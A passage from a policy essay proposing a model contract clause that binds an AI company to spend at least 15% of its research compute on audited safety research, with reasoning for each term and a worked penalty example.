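Gyges is right that six invited evaluators can't force the company to do anything when it can edit their report. Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, also has its own reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. But Gyges wrote before METR published its November findings, which were more awkward for Anthropic than the objection would predict. The evaluators are useful for reporting what they see, but they would be a check on the company only if somebody else chose them, paid them and decided what they may publish.

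### A model clause

The clause below is for a contract between one AI company and an independent trust that funds safety research. A legislature could adapt it for a statute.

1. The Company shall use at least 15% of its research compute for safety research in each calendar year, and at least 10% in each quarter.
2. Research compute means all computing for research and development by the Company, or by others on its behalf, in a common unit at published conversion rates. Idle machines do not count.
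3. The commitment lasts five years, and only the Trust can release the Company from it or change its terms.
4. Safety research means work to understand, prevent or detect harmful behaviour and misuse of AI systems. It excludes work that the Company expects to make its models more capable, and the cost of running safeguards. The Company shall publish the results within a year, except for details that would help an attacker.
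5. At least a fifth of the safety compute shall go to outside researchers whom the Trust selects. The Company shall give them the access to its models that their projects need.
6. Within 30 days of each quarter's end, the Company shall publish the share, the conversion rates, the estimated error and descriptions of 30 safety projects, sampled at random in proportion to compute.
7. The Trust shall appoint an auditor who holds no shares in the Company, and pay the auditor from fees that the Company deposits in advance. The auditor may inspect any job record and interview any employee. The Company may remove trade secrets from the published audit, but not the auditor's conclusions or the measured share.
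8. If the Company falls short, the Trust shall take 150% of the market price of the missing compute from a deposit equal to six months' minimum, and spend it on independent safety research. The Company shall then refill the deposit.

The commitment is a share of research compute because safety and capability research compete most directly for it. The total includes research done by others for the developer, so that the developer can't reduce its commitment by sending capability research to a contractor. Staff hours would be a sensible second measure, though they will become less informative as AI agents do more of the research.

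Choosing the fraction is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's strict estimate for its own safety work was about 6%, so a commitment of 15% would very probably add research and leave some room for measurement error. A commitment of a third would add more, but the money might be hard to spend well at first.

The 10% quarterly minimum allows for a training run that temporarily raises total research compute by half, but still prevents the company from putting off the whole commitment until December. Only the Trust can release the company from the commitment, because the people who signed it could leave within the five years.

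The definition follows Dean and Larsen's strict line on capability, and adds a publication requirement because a minimum needs proof that the research was worth doing. It will still produce disputes, but the Trust can change the wording as the company and the auditor find faults. The commitment can't substitute for open release without the fifth for outside researchers, because a company could otherwise meet the whole commitment without giving anyone else access to its models.

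Quarterly reports are less frequent than Dean and Larsen's, so they give rivals less insight into the company's plans. The auditor's terms are based on METR's experience. A company may have good reasons to withhold a training method, but it shouldn't be able to withhold the answer to the question the audit is meant to resolve.

The penalty comes out of a deposit, so the Trust doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. If a company's research compute costs $4 billion a year, it must spend at least $600 million on safety compute and deposit $300 million. If it spends only $400 million, it is $200 million short and forfeits the entire deposit. Courts in the United States often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far larger than the likely harm. This penalty exceeds the shortfall by 50%, which is defensible as the cost of arranging the missing research late and elsewhere, but a punitive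 fine would need a statute. A desperate company might still decide that getting ahead of a rival is worth $300 million. The forfeited money would then pay for safety research that the company doesn't control.
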